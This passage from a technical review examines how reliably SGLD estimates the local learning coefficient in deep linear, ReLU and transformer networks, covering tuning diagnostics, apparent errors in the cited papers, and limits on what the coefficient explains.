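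With Furman and Lau's settings for networks of this size, each entry in the blocks would drift by about 0.07. For inputs with unit variance, the product of the ten blocks would then add about 3 to the estimate instead of 687.5, so the estimate would be 15% too low. Larger steps would move the blocks faster but would also destabilise the curved directions. The LLC at generic parameters usually depends less on such blocks. At the earlier two-layer point with ranks 90 and 60, curved directions account for the whole LLC.

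RMSProp preconditioning should help with this problem, because weights with small gradients take larger steps. But it overestimated the LLC at generic parameters, as AdamSGLD did, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. One possible explanation is that the step size depends on the gradients, which makes the chain sample a somewhat different distribution unless the update includes a correction term. The benchmark's version has none. In the small networks, the two momentum samplers performed best across both kinds of parameter. It is unknown whether they or the preconditioned samplers would be more accurate at generic parameters in large networks.

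### Warning signs in a run

Furman and Lau recommend two checks that do not require an exact value. The first uses the acceptance test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a classical sampler that rejects some of its proposed moves. For about one SGLD step in twenty, they compute the probability that MALA would have accepted it. They use this probability only to monitor the chain, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

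Their instructions for reaching the target range appear to be reversed, because they advise a larger step size when average acceptance is too low and a smaller one when it is too high. Larger steps lower acceptance, so a low average calls for a smaller step size, and a high one leaves room for a larger step and a shorter run. The expanded version of the paper by Lau and colleagues gives the same instructions. The printed formula also defines the step size differently from the SGLD update, so anyone who implements it has to use half of SGLD's ε as the step size.

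Tuning by size class alone does not seem to be enough, because the average acceptance in Furman and Lau's runs still varied widely between networks and was low for some. They attribute this variation to differences in local geometry and warn that the estimates for the networks with low acceptance may be poor.

The second check is to plot the loss over the run and keep sampling until it is flat. Furman and Lau warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a significant underestimate. A flat plot may not be sufficient, however. In the ten-layer example, the missing part of the loss grows as the tenth power of the number of steps, so the plot could look flat while the estimate was still 15% too low.

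An estimate above d/2 is also a clear sign of failure, since no LLC can exceed that value. Estimates from RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD tend to jump to orders of magnitude above d/2 when the step size is just above its usable range. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, and its loss plots do not make the problem obvious. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore consider the RMSProp version easier to tune.

Negative estimates have a different cause. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the estimator to networks trained to satisfy differential equations, explains that the chain must have spent much of its time at a lower loss than it started with. This can happen when the starting point is not a true minimum, as on the slope described earlier. According to Lau and colleagues, a chain can also leave a true local minimum for a nearby region of lower loss.

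Smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull can turn a negative estimate positive, but each also restricts exploration and can make the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain, so that the loss still levels off. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps does not change how far the chain can diffuse, so it reduces the error from large steps without restricting exploration further.

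## What does the match show about networks without known exact values?

Most networks of practical interest have nonlinear layers and no known exact LLC to compare estimates with. Furman and Lau conclude that SGLD is reliable for DLNs when properly tuned. They add that this does not establish its accuracy in nonlinear networks, and that settling the question requires new mathematics. But they did run two indirect tests on nonlinear networks.

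### Indirect tests in ReLU networks

The first test compared SGLD with MALA in a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units each, with about 800 weights in total. Furman and Lau drew the weights at random, used the network to label between 100 and 100,000 inputs, and gave both samplers the same true weights and step size. MALA computed full gradients and could reject moves, while SGLD used minibatches of 32. The two samplers' estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets.

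This suggests that minibatch noise and the missing rejection test caused little error in that network's estimate. But two samplers can agree and both be wrong, as happened in the smallest DLN, where SGLD and the No-U-Turn Sampler gave nearly the same estimate and both were far too low.

The second test checked whether the estimates stay the same when a ReLU network is rescaled without changing its output. The rescaling divides a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplies its outgoing weights by α. This multiplies every volume in parameter space by the same constant, so it does not change the LLC, although it does change many measures of flatness based on second derivatives. Furman and Lau varied α over eight orders of magnitude in small networks, and the estimates stayed the same up to sampling error.

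To get this result, Furman and Lau had to set the step size of each rescaled layer by hand. Weights that are 1,000 times smaller need noise that is 1,000 times smaller, and so a step size a million times smaller. (The factors printed in the paper are the reciprocals of the correct ones, presumably by mistake.) With the correct factors, the gradient and noise terms move the rescaled network exactly as they would move the original, and only the Gaussian pull can make the results differ. The test is therefore mostly a check of the code. With one step size for all weights, the layer with small weights would require tiny steps, and the layer with large weights would hardly move in a run of ordinary length. Furman and Lau note that in practice the factors have to come from an adaptive method.

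### Nonlinear networks with exact values

A few nonlinear networks have known LLCs. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived some for a small network that compresses its inputs into fewer hidden dimensions and reconstructs them through ReLU units. With six inputs and two hidden dimensions, the network has two weights and one bias for each input, or 18 parameters in total. If each input's two weights are drawn as an arrow in a plane, the arrows' tips form a regular polygon at several critical points of the loss.

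Rotating a hexagon does not change the loss, but moving in the other 17 directions does, so its LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth arrow has length zero and a negative bias keeps its output off. Those three parameters can vary freely, as can the rotation, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 14/2 = 7. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and the hexagon 0.048. When Chen and colleagues tracked SGD training, the estimated LLC jumped each time the loss dropped, as the theory would predict for a move from a pentagon to a hexagon.

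The toy model adds a nonlinearity, but in other ways it is an easier test than a DLN. It is tiny, and the LLC at these polygons is half the number of directions that change the loss. The sampler does not have to handle crossings between sets of optimal parameters.

Aoyagi's 2025 paper makes larger tests possible by extending the DLN formula to ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width. Such a network is linear across inputs that turn on the same hidden units. Units that are off for every input drop out, and the remaining units form groups. The learning coefficient is the sum of the values the DLN formula gives for these groups, with the biases counted as one extra input.

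A network with ten inputs, twenty hidden units with biases, and ten outputs has 420 parameters. If every unit is on for every input, the network is a two-layer DLN with eleven inputs, and its LLC is 55 when its overall matrix has rank 10. If each unit instead switches on at its own boundary within the data, each forms its own group and contributes 10 to the LLC, for a total of 200. Running SGLD at both kinds of point would take little compute and would test whether the estimator can recover very different values in one nonlinear architecture.

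Aoyagi recommends using exact values to validate numerical work. Hitchcock and Hoogland still use only deep linear networks in the 2026 revision of their benchmark, and leave other degenerate models to future work.

A test should avoid points where several units share a boundary inside the data, because the formula seems to fail there. For example, in a network with one input x, two hidden units can each supply half of the function max(0, x). Moving their boundaries to t and −t changes the output only between those two points, by at most t/2, so the loss grows as |t|³. This direction adds 1/3 to the LLC, for a total of 4/3, but the formula gives 1 if the two units form one group and 2 if they form two. Aoyagi's proof does not cover how the boundaries move with the weights. Chen and colleagues encounter a related difficulty in the toy model. Singular learning theory normally assumes that the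 loss is analytic (locally equal to a power series), but the toy model's loss is not analytic at the squares.

### Two cases without exact values

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on a small language model, a transformer with four layers of attention. They estimated the refined LLC of individual attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. To estimate a head's refined LLC, they varied only that head's weights and held the others fixed.

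Without exact values, the samplers could be compared only on stability. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training, unlike plain SGLD, and had fewer spikes in its loss plots. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned NaN, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without obvious warning.

An LLC curve may be smooth and consistent but still wrong, for example if the RMSProp version overestimates the LLC as it did at generic parameters in DLNs. Nobody knows whether the weights of a trained attention head behave more like special or generic parameters.

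The other case is *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), which proposes an alternative to sampling. The method looks for directions in parameter space that the network has stopped using and measures how quickly the output distribution changes along each one. Shirodkar objects that SGLD needs tuning for every model and returns a single number that cannot be traced to particular directions.

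Shirodkar ran SGLD on a transformer trained on an arithmetic task. After a search over a five-by-five grid of settings, the estimate for the whole network was 116.7 ± 2.2 and passed a standard convergence check. A run with settings fixed in advance gave 157 ± 57 and failed the same check. Shirodkar concludes that the fixed settings do not transfer. The wide spread and failed check do show that they worked badly, but the gap of 40 between the two averages probably doesn't measure error. The label on the second run refers to a network with a different activation function, so the averages probably belong to different networks.

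The small error bar on the first estimate also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. For one block of the same network, SGLD gave a higher estimate, 147 ± 2, again without signs of trouble. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, holding some weights fixed can only remove curved directions, so a block should not have a higher LLC than the whole network. Either the loss is not close to quadratic here, or at least one estimate is far from the true value. Different settings for the two estimates could also contribute to the discrepancy.

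Shirodkar then restricted the sampler to a single dead unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights had collapsed. The estimate was negative, and no setting fixed it. By Shirodkar's analysis, the dead direction has a coefficient of only 1/6, so even a very small error in the reference loss would outweigh it.

SGLD did better in another of Shirodkar's experiments, where the correct value was approximately known. In one group of small transformers, a scaling factor had shrunk to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so one block received the same input for every token. According to Shirodkar, changing that block's weights had no effect on the output, so its LLC should be close to zero. The median SGLD estimate was 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the same block in networks trained with six other optimizers. The estimator can evidently detect a block that has stopped working, though this is much easier than measuring the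 LLC of a working one.

### Do relative changes need less accuracy?

Furman and Lau compare their use of exact values to experimental physics, where researchers test procedures against known values and then apply the ones that work where the answer is unknown. Furman and Lau regard the results on deep linear networks as empirical support for studies that already use the estimator on nonlinear networks.

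Many of these studies belong to developmental interpretability, which examines how structure forms in a network during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in the LLC to study stages of training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the refined LLC to attention heads.

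Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that relative changes in the LLC often matter more in such work than its absolute value. If an estimator were always 15% too low, its estimates would still rise and fall at the right times. This holds only if the error stays roughly constant during training. In DLNs, the error varies with the kind of parameter, and plain SGLD estimates are accurate at generic parameters but too low at special ones.

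The difference can be large enough to reverse a trend. Consider two DLNs with ten layers of width 100:

- The first has a target of rank 30, and its weights are at a typical point of the largest component, where every layer has rank 93. Its LLC is 3,897.5. All of this comes from ordinary curved directions, so SGLD should give about the right value.
- The second is the earlier ten-layer example, with a target of rank 50 and special parameters. Its LLC is 4,437.5, but with the settings used there, SGLD would give about 3,750.

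If training took a network from the first state to the second, its LLC would rise by 540 while the estimate fell by about 150. This change may never happen in training, but the example shows that a change in the kind of degeneracy can affect the estimate more than a change in the LLC does.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's ranking test does not rule this out, because every network in it was at a special parameter. The networks also differed greatly in size, with widths from 500 to 2,000 in the class with about 10 million weights. The LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, so width alone could change it sixteenfold. Checkpoints from a single training run may differ in LLC by only a few percent, and they may also differ in the kind of degeneracy.

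SGLD is also hard to tune. Shirodkar compared 18 checkpoints from networks trained on the same task with different optimizers, and found no single SGLD configuration that gave positive, converged estimates for all of them. Even with settings chosen separately for each checkpoint, seven of the 18 estimates were negative or had not converged.

Separate settings also make the remaining estimates harder to compare. Shirodkar used 960 sequences and chose γ from 10 and 100. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 140, so a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.47 to the estimate when γ is 10 and 0.29 when γ is 100. Two identical networks could therefore get clearly different estimates. Using one configuration for every checkpoint avoids this, but sampling may then fail to converge at some checkpoints.

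Some uses of LLC estimates also depend on the size of a change. In the toy model, Bayesian learning favours the pentagon when there is little data and the hexagon when there is more. If smaller terms are ignored, the switch comes when n times the difference in loss equals log n times the difference in LLC, where n is the number of data points. The true difference in LLC is 1.5. If the estimated difference were 1, the predicted value of n/log n at the switch would be a third too low.

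The argument from relative changes is strongest for large, abrupt jumps that appear at several step sizes and with more than one sampler. It is much weaker for slow drifts of a few percent, because a gradual change in the sampler's error would look the same.

### What an accurate LLC would explain

A separate criticism of the theory would apply even if every estimate were exact. Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), published before the DLN test, that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they perform well on new data. Degeneracy determines which functions a model favours in Bayesian learning, but it does not explain why those functions should be simple or fit the real world.

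Furman and Lau accept a similar limit and illustrate it with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a complex one, such as a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 1. The loss grows as the square of the distance from that point, so the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 0. The loss then grows as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16, and by this measure f₂ is less complex than f₁.

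The LLC measures how precisely a particular model's parameters must be set to implement a function, and the same functions could rank differently in another model. Furman and Lau say that it would be circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC alone.

They also find their example contrived. In a real network, the parameters define the computation itself, much as source code does, rather than moving between two ready-made functions. They therefore think the LLC might track a more general kind of complexity in neural networks, but they leave this question for future work. Better estimates could help investigate it, for instance by showing whether ranking tasks by LLC gives the same order in different architectures. The match in DLNs is not evidence either way, because it concerns only whether SGLD measures the LLC correctly.
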